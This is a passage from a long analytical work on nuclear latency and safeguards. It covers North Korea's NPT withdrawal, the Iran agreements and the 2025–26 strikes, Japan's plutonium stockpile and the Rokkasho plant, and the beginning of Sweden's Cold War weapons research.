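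Inspectors checked this account by taking samples. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same operation. This was good evidence that the declaration was false, but it did not show how much plutonium was missing. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said it might be grams or kilograms. American analysts knew that the reactor had stopped for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to replace some of the fuel. They estimated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

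The IAEA asked to visit two sites where satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the agency's alleged bias. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

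Inspection worked better than the 1946 consultants might have expected. Within months of their first visit, inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was false, but the agency could not compel the country to correct it.

### The Agreed Framework

In the spring of 1994 the operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. They ignored the IAEA's requests to set some aside for measurement, and so destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had already made. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon and prepared to reinforce its troops in South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, where the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the nuclear programme.

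Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea stopped the reactor and the reprocessing plant and halted construction of two much larger reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, and the unloaded rods remained there in sealed containers. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors of a type less convenient for making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. It would also arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until much of that reactor was complete.

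North Korea was short of energy and agreed in the deal to exchange its own reactors for foreign ones, which gives some support to its claim that it wanted electricity. It could also give a technical reason for reprocessing, because the metal casing of its fuel corrodes in storage ponds. But American officials saw no power lines leading away from the reactor. North Korea had no reactor that burned plutonium, so its reprocessing plant, like the one at Trombay, had no evident civilian customer. It had also lied about what the plant had produced. The small Soviet reactor was civilian in any ordinary sense, but the larger reactor and the reprocessing plant were probably meant at least to keep open the option of building a weapon.

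Under the 1946 plan, foreign governments could have objected as soon as they recognised the building in the photographs, so nobody would have needed to settle this.

The freeze lasted eight years. It stopped North Korea making more plutonium at Yongbyon and finishing the larger reactors, which American officials thought could together have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the rods and the engineers who knew how to reprocess them stayed in the country.

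### The enrichment dispute

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly told North Korean officials that the United States knew they had a secret enrichment programme. Kelly's delegation reported that they had admitted it. North Korea later denied any admission but insisted that it was entitled to nuclear weapons and more. It had promised South Korea that it would not have an enrichment plant, and the Agreed Framework committed it to implementing that promise.

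The Americans were right that North Korea was seeking centrifuges. It had obtained samples from Khan, and its agents were trying to buy large quantities of suitable metal tubes. It is much less clear how far it had got by 2002, and American officials later expressed only moderate confidence that it had been working towards a production plant at the time. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges in a newly equipped hall at Yongbyon.

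The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. The next month North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. There was a good case for confronting North Korea about enrichment, but its uranium programme was probably still years from making a bomb. The response to that programme ended a verified freeze on plutonium, which North Korea could separate within months.

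### Article X and the missing day

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are. Other governments can bargain or threaten during that time, but Article X doesn't let them block the withdrawal.

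North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and said it would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, before suspending that withdrawal.

The treaty does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. One can argue that it does not forbid suspension either, and that in 1993 the United States had accepted a joint statement that referred to it. But if suspension were allowed, a government could give notice once, suspend it on the last day, and keep the right to leave overnight indefinitely, which would defeat the purpose of the warning. The events of 2003 also differed from those of 1993, so the other parties could reasonably expect a new explanation and another three months' notice.

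Even on the stricter view, North Korea could have been out of the treaty by April 2003 if its announcement counted as a valid new notice. The treaty's members have never agreed whether it counted. At their meeting that spring, the chairman took charge of North Korea's nameplate so that nobody would have to decide whether to display it. In October 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea both retract its announcement and return to the treaty, which left the question open. In September 2026 the IAEA board's agenda still had an item called "Application of safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea", and the agency's staff were still reporting on it (EU, 2026).

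### Plutonium made by a member

The legal dispute had little effect on what North Korea could do with its fuel. The 8,000 fuel rods had been used in the reactor while North Korea was a member of the NPT, and inspectors had monitored them for eight years. North Korea said it reprocessed them in 2003. When Hecker visited in January 2004, the storage pond was empty. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, with a yield of less than a kiloton. Much of the plutonium available for the test came from those rods.

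Wohlstetter had feared that a country could come close to a bomb without breaking its promises. North Korea did break them, by making a false declaration and obstructing inspectors, but an honest member that later decided to leave the treaty could have used the rods just as quickly. North Korea's safeguards agreement was to last only as long as it remained in the treaty, so a valid withdrawal would have ended its obligation to keep the plutonium in peaceful use.

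In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and encouraged exporters to keep a right to take back what they had supplied. Such a right would help against a country that had bought its plants abroad, but it would have done little about Yongbyon, where North Korea had built the main reactor and the reprocessing plant itself.

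North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, most recently in 2017, and inspectors have not been in the country since 2009. SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 it had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. Most of the uncertainty concerns uranium, because outsiders can see when a reactor is running but have trouble telling what is happening in a centrifuge hall. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, put North Korea's stock of highly enriched uranium at up to 2,000 kilograms. At 90 per cent enrichment, that would be about 70 significant quantities.

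### Natanz

Iran's nuclear programme began under Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, which started up in 1967, and Iran joined the NPT when it took effect in 1970. Its safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, three days before India's test.

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran's government was secretly building a nuclear plant at Natanz. It turned out to be a partly underground enrichment plant with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Building it quietly did not necessarily break the rules. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the original rule required a country to provide design information only about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A government could therefore lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant before telling anyone. Iran later accepted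 a newer version of the rule, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build, but stopped applying it in February 2021.

Inspectors who went to Iran in 2003 found clearer violations. Iran had imported uranium without declaring it and had used some of it in secret enrichment tests. It had also carried out small experiments in separating plutonium in the 1990s. Iran twice agreed with European governments to suspend enrichment, but both suspensions broke down, and in 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. The council ordered Iran to stop enriching and then imposed sanctions, but Iran continued. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow.

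### The year's warning in the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American officials believed Iran could at that time produce enough material for one weapon in two or three months. They wanted to extend this period, known as the breakout time, to at least a year for at least a decade, so that inspectors could notice a breach and governments could respond before Iran had the material.

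The negotiators chose limits that would together produce the one-year figure. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in the chemical form used in centrifuges. It could enrich at Natanz with about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges, but not at Fordow. It removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that would have been well suited to making plutonium. Before the end of 2015, it shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

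Iran thus kept an activity that the 1946 report had called dangerous, but on a scale too small to make a bomb quickly. The consultants had used a similar rule about quantity for laboratories and small reactors. Applying it to a working enrichment industry required much closer inspection, including inspection of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA (2025) estimated the annual cost of this monitoring and of using its wider inspection rights in Iran at €10.4 million.

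Critics pointed out that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, leaving Iran free to build a much larger industry. They also objected that Iran could continue some research on better centrifuges. These were serious objections, because a government could comply fully and still end up with a shorter breakout time than it had in 2015. The agreement's defenders replied that no available alternative would provide as much time or access.

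President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, before its limits expired, and restored sanctions. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it started enriching to 60 per cent. By 2024 American officials estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran had shipped out most of its uranium in 2015, but its engineers had kept their skills and used them to install better centrifuges.

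### The stock before the strikes

In its last estimate, the IAEA put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Other governments were worried about the 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, less than a twentieth of the total by weight. This material would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The inspectors had measured all but 8 kilograms of it and worked out the rest from operating records.

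Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs little further enrichment for use in a weapon. A small hidden plant that would need ten years to make a significant quantity from natural uranium could make it from the 60 per cent stock in less than three months. Small installations that would once have been unimportant therefore became a serious concern.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because of its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

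### Two wars and the missing uranium

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites until 24 June 2025, and American forces struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

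Some inspections resumed. In September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how the agency would return to all declared sites. Between the two wars its inspectors visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. They did not enter the bombed facilities. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for a full account of the uranium.

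The IAEA relied on commercial satellite pictures for the places it could not visit. In early February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency and Western governments believed that most of the 60 per cent material was intact, according to a Reuters dispatch in ThePrint.

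American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The new war damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and a strike hit a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power station.

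The IAEA's June 2026 report could not establish how much damage the bombing had done to Iran's nuclear programme, because the agency had no access to the sites. It could not verify the size of Iran's stock of enriched uranium or the number of centrifuges, or say whether Iran was still enriching. Some of these gaps predated the bombing, since Iran had shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021. The Algemeiner's headline, *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change Despite War*, could give the impression that the bombing had achieved nothing, which the report does not support.

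On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant Iran had declared at Isfahan the year before. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnels. In the most recent quarter, inspectors visited only Bushehr, whose peaceful use few governments dispute.

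### Iran's case and the grounds for doubting it

Iran says that its programme is entirely peaceful and that it has a right under the NPT to enrich uranium. Its officials have often cited a religious ruling by Ayatollah Ali Khamenei against nuclear weapons. They blame the loss of inspections on the attackers. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei denied any non-compliance by Iran and said that what others called non-compliance resulted from the bombing.

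This is a fair complaint about the damaged sites. No rule covers how a country should admit inspectors to a plant that other IAEA members have just bombed and may bomb again, and Iran might reasonably fear that an inspector's findings would help the attackers choose their next targets. But the original finding of non-compliance came the day before the first attack and concerned conduct since 2019. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said in September 2026 that safe access was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The IAEA says there is no technical obstacle, and the traffic at Isfahan suggests that Iranians could at least reach the tunnels.

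The 60 per cent uranium is harder to reconcile with a civilian programme. Bushehr uses low-enriched fuel supplied by Russia, and the Tehran Research Reactor uses fuel enriched to 20 per cent. Iran said in 2021 that it wanted more highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes. However, the IAEA noted in its June report that the Iranian facility for extracting such isotopes was not processing uranium, and that no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

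The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect that uranium traces at undeclared sites could provide further evidence of that effort.

This evidence does not prove that Iran had decided to build a weapon in 2025. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and Grossi said that having the material did not mean having a bomb. The evidence fits hedging better than either a purely civilian programme or a race for a weapon. The stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent also gave Iran something to trade for sanctions relief. But Iran had probably gone past what Volpe calls the sweet spot, because each step closer to a bomb made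 a promise to stop there less believable. Its latency also failed to deter the attacks, which Israel justified by citing how close Iran was to a bomb.

### What force and agreements achieved

The Pentagon said in July 2025 that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by up to two years. In an early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested a delay of a few months. The estimates differ partly because they depend on what Iran is assumed to need to rebuild. Replacing an industrial enrichment plant could take years, but bringing the 440.9 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 60 per cent up to weapons grade needs far fewer centrifuges, and Iran may have some that inspectors have not seen since 2021. Making a weapon from that uranium would take more time and depend on specialists and workshops that Israel also attacked.

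Agreements dealt with the material more effectively than bombing did. The 2015 agreement removed most of Iran's uranium from the country and let inspectors measure what was left. The bombing destroyed far more machinery than Iran had ever agreed to give up, but inspectors lost track of the most dangerous part of the stock. Before June 2025, governments knew that Iran could make bomb material within a week or two, and they would probably have found out if it had started. Making it would probably take longer now, but governments might not know that Iran had begun.

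The Agreed Framework had a similar advantage over the strike that Clinton considered. It stopped plutonium production for eight years, and inspectors could confirm that it had. Bombing the reactor in 1994 would also have stopped it from producing plutonium, but would not have accounted for any that North Korea had already separated, and might have started a war. However, North Korea could undo the agreement in a few weeks because it still had the rods and the reprocessing plant. Iran needed longer after 2019 because it had to rebuild its uranium stock. An agreement that removes material therefore protects for longer than one that only seals it.

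Neither method removed the two countries' technical knowledge. Iranian engineers have designed and built several generations of centrifuge, and North Korean engineers built a reactor and an enrichment plant despite decades of sanctions. Both methods depended on decisions that later governments could reverse. The United States left the 2015 agreement while Iran was keeping to it, and the 2025 strikes were followed by another campaign eight months later. American intelligence analysts thought the 2026 strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position in negotiations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

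The IAEA's board waited until 9 September 2026 to send the previous year's finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, which its statute requires it to do. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments said that the board had repeatedly delayed to give Iran time to change course. The board voted 23 to 3, with Russia and China among the three against. Both can veto any new measures by the council, a power that Baruch's proposal would have removed for punishing violations.

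Iran's parliament has been considering whether the country should leave the NPT, as North Korea did in 2003. Ebrahim Azizi, head of its national security committee, said in November that several bills for withdrawal were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Under Article X, Iran would have to give three months' notice. When North Korea left, its fuel rods were at least in a known pond, with seals that it had to break. If Iran gave notice now, nobody outside the country could say where its uranium was when the three months began.

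## How close to a weapon is Japan?

Iran had just over ten significant quantities of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025. Japan has about 1,240 significant quantities of separated plutonium at home and owns three and a half times as much in Europe. It also has an enrichment plant and is the only country without nuclear weapons that is still building an industrial reprocessing plant. The NPT allows Japan to own both kinds of plant for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA has found no evidence of any other purpose.

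### Forty-four tonnes of plutonium

Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), gives the following figures for the end of 2025. The last column shows each figure divided by 8 kilograms and rounded.

| Location | Separated plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 | 1,240 |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
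| Total | 44,392 | 5,550 |

The plutonium in Europe comes from used fuel that Japanese power companies sent there for reprocessing. The companies intend to bring it home as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that some ordinary power reactors can burn. About 1.3 tonnes arrived from France in this form in 2025, which raised the amount in Japan but not the total. The plutonium in Britain is harder to use because Britain closed its mixed-oxide fuel plant after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

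About 7 tonnes of the separated plutonium in Japan is at reprocessing and fuel plants, mostly as mixed-oxide powder. Most of the rest is in finished fuel. Japan has another 201 tonnes of plutonium in used reactor fuel, which it would have to reprocess before using the plutonium in a weapon.

The figure of 1,240 significant quantities overstates Japan's readiness because it measures only material, and a first bomb would take just as long with a tenth of the stock. To make a weapon, the government would have to remove plutonium from under the IAEA's seals and cameras, separate it from the uranium and turn it into metal. For planning, the IAEA assumes that a country can turn unused mixed-oxide fuel into weapon components in one to three weeks if it has already built and tested all the workshops it needs. Japan has no known weapons laboratory or tested design.

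In 2006 the Sankei newspaper reported on an internal government paper, which estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years or more to build and cost 200 billion to 300 billion yen. Officials assumed that plutonium from power reactors would be unsuitable, so Japan would first have to build a different type of reactor to produce better plutonium. If that assumption was wrong, the time estimate is too long.

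### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7 per cent plutonium-240, the most common of the unwanted isotopes that build up while fuel is in a reactor. Power companies leave fuel in for years to get as much energy from it as they can, so the resulting reactor-grade plutonium contains much more plutonium-240. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the two isotopes that Japan's Cabinet Office counts as fissile, make up only 67 per cent of the country's domestic plutonium stock.

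The other isotopes give off extra neutrons and heat, which make a weapon less predictable and its material harder to handle. Some Japanese advocates of reprocessing concluded that the material was useless for weapons. Ryukichi Imai, a former ambassador who had worked on non-proliferation, wrote in 1993 that it was quite unfit for a bomb.

American officials and weapons physicists argued that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in a weapon. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, has questioned how much the test proves. The plutonium came from Britain, its exact composition is still secret, and in 1962 the term "reactor-grade" covered material much closer to weapons-grade than what today's power reactors produce.

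Pellaud's objection weakens the 1962 test as evidence, but the American case does not depend on it. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, concluded from the physics that the difficulties of making a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium differed in degree rather than in kind from those of using weapons-grade plutonium. The US Department of Energy took the same view in 1997, adding that even a country with little experience could get a powerful explosion. The IAEA applies its 8-kilogram figure to nearly all plutonium, whatever its grade.

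No country is known to have built an arsenal from reactor-grade plutonium. Hughes noticed in 1964 that India seemed to be changing the fuel at CIRUS early enough to get better plutonium. A Japanese government that wanted a dependable missile warhead without testing it would have good reason to do the same, which gives the 2006 estimate some support. But Japan's engineers could probably use reactor-grade plutonium if they had to, so Imai's claim was wrong and the stock would let Japan build a cruder weapon sooner.

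### How Washington came to accept the programme

The American disclosure came during a dispute with Japan over reprocessing. In early 1977 Japan was about to start a reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, designed to handle 210 tonnes of used fuel a year. Most of the fuel contained uranium that the United States had enriched, and under a 1968 agreement Japan could reprocess it only if both governments determined that inspectors could safeguard the plant effectively. In April President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States and urged other countries to reconsider theirs.

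Japan had ratified the NPT only the year before, after a long debate at home. Its negotiators argued that Article IV entitled them to the plant, that a country with almost no fuel of its own needed to recycle what it imported, and that the United States was not making the same demands of its European allies. Gerard Smith, who had once explained to Dulles that power reactors make plutonium, led the talks for Carter.

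In September the two governments agreed that the plant could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. Japan postponed a plant for converting the plutonium and agreed to study ways of keeping it mixed with uranium. It later adopted such a process, which is why so much of today's stock is mixed-oxide powder. To use this plutonium in a bomb, someone would first have to separate it chemically from the uranium, which is not very difficult for a country that already reprocesses fuel.

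The two governments extended the arrangement several times. A new agreement, in force since July 1988, replaced case-by-case American approval with advance consent for 30 years. It continued automatically in 2018, and either side can now end it with six months' notice. South Korea has asked for the same rights but has not obtained them.

Carter's officials had objected to the activity itself, much as the 1946 consultants did. By 1988 the United States was in effect judging the plants' owner, Japan, which was a close ally and accepted full inspection. Such a judgement can be sound when a government makes it but out of date 30 years later, while the plants are still standing.

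### Rokkasho

Tokai is now being dismantled. Its much larger successor is at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, where Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began construction in 1993. The company has moved the completion date 27 times, most recently to the end of March 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The governor of Aomori, Soichiro Miyashita, said completion would "definitely be delayed" again, while the government's chief spokesman insisted that the date stood. In July an official of the national energy agency told Miyashita that completion might slip, according to a Kyodo report in the Saitama Shimbun (2026). One cause of the delay to 2027 was a review of the plant's earthquake resistance, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

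If the current plan holds, Rokkasho will separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives a rate of 3.2 tonnes, or 400 significant quantities, a year by financial year 2030. The plant would then run at half its maximum capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

Such amounts are difficult to safeguard by accounting alone. An error of 1 per cent in measuring 3.2 tonnes is 32 kilograms, or four significant quantities. In 2003 Japan disclosed a gap of 206 kilograms in the accounts at Tokai, about 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant was supposed to have separated since 1977. Officials later attributed most of this to waste and to overestimates of what the fuel had contained, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Nobody found evidence of theft or diversion. Because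 accounting can leave such gaps, inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and a constant presence at the plant, and they look for undeclared activity elsewhere in the country. On this broader evidence, the IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 2025.

Rokkasho also has Japan's commercial enrichment plant. Asaishi (2026), who represents a group suing to stop the whole complex, gives its planned size as 450 tonnes of separative work a year, down from 1,500. If reconfigured, a plant of that size could in principle produce about 80 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year. The argument about reactor-grade plutonium would not apply to this route. Japan would still have to expel or deceive the inspectors, and find enough uranium after its foreign suppliers stopped deliveries.

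### The case that Japan is hedging

In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador privately that if others had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. Three years later he announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan does not possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed the principles in 1971, but they are not law. Japanese governments have held since the 1950s that the constitution does not forbid nuclear weapons kept to the minimum needed for self-defence.

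Between 1968 and 1970, scholars secretly studied the nuclear option for the Cabinet's research office. They concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs fairly easily but should not, because doing so would isolate the country, cost too much and alarm its neighbours. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper is stronger evidence of hedging. It recommended that Japan stay without nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them, and resist foreign interference with that potential.

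Politicians have occasionally described the civilian industry in similar terms. Ichiro Ozawa, then an opposition leader, said in 2002 that the plutonium in Japan's power stations would be enough for thousands of warheads. In 2011, after Fukushima, the former defence minister Shigeru Ishiba argued for keeping the reactors partly because they would let Japan build a weapon fairly quickly, which he regarded as a tacit deterrent. This was a clear statement of latent deterrence, though Ishiba did not want Japan to have the bomb. He was not in the cabinet at the time, but became prime minister in 2024.

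In 2012 parliament added national security to the aims of the law that limits atomic energy to peaceful purposes. Ministers said the phrase referred to safeguards and protection against terrorism. The change alarmed South Korean commentators, who saw it as a first step towards a military programme.

### The case for a failed energy policy

Japan's official reason for reprocessing is that it has few energy resources and should reuse its fuel. It originally planned to burn the plutonium in fast reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use. Monju, the prototype, started up in 1994 and leaked sodium the next year. It ran for only about 250 days before the government decided to scrap it in 2016. A smaller experimental reactor, Joyo, has been idle since 2007, and in April its operator put off the restart again, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*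 (2026).

The power companies then planned to use mixed-oxide fuel in 16 to 18 ordinary reactors by 2010. Because of local opposition and the Fukushima accident, only four use it. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which reviews the companies' plans every year, expects them to use about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in each of the financial years 2026 and 2027, and none in 2028. Rokkasho may separate as much as 1.4 tonnes in 2028. Japan's total stock of separated plutonium could therefore reach 45 tonnes by March 2029, although the commission has had a policy of reducing it since 2018. The commission calls the increase temporary, because newly separated plutonium will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel.

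Aomori prefecture's terms for storing used fuel explain much of why a government would spend more than 15 trillion yen on a programme with such poor prospects, even without an ulterior motive. The prefecture accepted used fuel from the rest of the country on the understanding that Rokkasho would reprocess it, and under a 1998 agreement the fuel must be removed if the project fails. Other reactors have limited room in their storage ponds, so cancellation could eventually force some of them to shut down. The companies would also have to write off a plant that Suzuki (2023), in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga*, described as more than 25 years behind schedule.

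Other facts also fit this explanation better than hedging. A government that wanted to be able to build weapons quickly would need tens of kilograms of plutonium well suited to weapons under its own control, but more than three-quarters of Japan's stock is in Europe and almost all of it is reactor-grade. In 2016 Japan gave up its most suitable material, sending the United States 331 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility, much of it weapons-grade.

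Japan would also have an unusual amount to lose by building a weapon. It imports all its uranium, and if it exploded a nuclear device, the United States could demand the return of material and equipment supplied under their agreement. Japan would also risk the American alliance that now protects it. Public opinion is another obstacle. *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026) cites an Asahi Shimbun poll of April 2026 in which 75 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the non-nuclear principles and 21 per cent wanted to revise them.

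The failed energy policy better explains the size of the stock. But the 1969 paper shows that some officials valued the option for its own sake. A programme can survive for commercial and local reasons while a few people in government welcome its military side effect. The known papers are too old to establish whether anyone in office still plans on that basis.

### The debate in 2026

Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, has reopened the argument about the three non-nuclear principles. As a minister in 2022, she objected to a sentence in the National Security Strategy committing Japan to them, according to *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (Takahashi, 2026). In December 2025, one of her security advisers said, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi said in July that Japan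 could not avoid discussing them.

The government is rewriting the strategy and two related documents by the end of 2026. In October Takaichi told parliament that Japan was upholding its three non-nuclear principles but there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to a Nikkei report cited in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). By November the leading proposal was to keep all three principles but let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, according to a Kyodo report summarised in Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). These would be American weapons. As Takahashi points out, the immediate question is whether to host an ally's weapons, which Japan could do without any plutonium of its own.

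Nuclear-powered submarines bear more directly on latency. The NPT permits submarine reactors because they are not explosives, and a country can ask the IAEA to suspend normal safeguards on the fuel while the navy uses it. If Japan did so, it would have nuclear material outside routine inspection for the first time since it joined the treaty. To acquire the submarines, Japan would also have to abandon the government's 1965 position, which ruled out nuclear propulsion for its forces until merchant ships commonly used it. On 20 November opponents gave the defence ministry a petition with 47,000 signatures. The ruling party's position is unclear. *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments* (Rahman, 2026) describes the submarines as a possible early purchase but also reports that a senior party member, Keitaro Ohno, said Japan had rejected them.

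China has objected to all of this. In August it complained about the plutonium, WION reported in *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan’s 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile* (2026). In *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2026), a column for China's state news agency, Lu calls the emergency exception the easiest first step towards a Japanese bomb. Lu also notes that Tokyo secretly let American ships carrying nuclear weapons use Japanese ports during the Cold War, so the principle against admitting them was never quite as strict as it sounded. But Japan admitted the ships for years without building any weapons, which weakens the case that the exception is a step towards a bomb.

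Japan regularly answers complaints about its plutonium stock by saying that all its nuclear material is under safeguards and that it holds no plutonium without a specific purpose. The IAEA's findings support the first claim. The second is harder to defend while the power companies have no plans to use any plutonium in 2028 and Rokkasho is due to produce more. China has a legitimate concern about the size of the stock, but it is asking for more openness than it offers. Both countries helped draw up the 1997 guidelines for publishing civilian plutonium holdings, but the Japanese Cabinet Office's table for the end of 2024 lists China's holdings as "Unreported".

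## Why did Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan stop short?

Japan has the plants it would need to make fissile material, but no known weapons programme. During the Cold War, by contrast, officials in Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan planned or worked towards a bomb, but none of the four completed a reprocessing plant that could have supplied the plutonium.

### Sweden's reactors and the limits on its research

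In 1949 Sweden's defence research institute, FOA, made an agreement with AB Atomenergi, a mostly state-owned civilian nuclear power company. FOA would study weapons, while the company would build reactors and a reprocessing plant. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019), the planners wanted a civilian programme that could easily support weapons production if parliament approved it. FOA's eventual goal was 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading army.

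The company chose heavy-water reactors, which could make plutonium from Swedish uranium without a foreign supplier to impose conditions. The choice also made sense for civilian reasons. In the early 1950s the United States was reluctant to export enriched uranium, and Sweden had some of the largest uranium deposits in the Western world, as Jonter notes in *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*.

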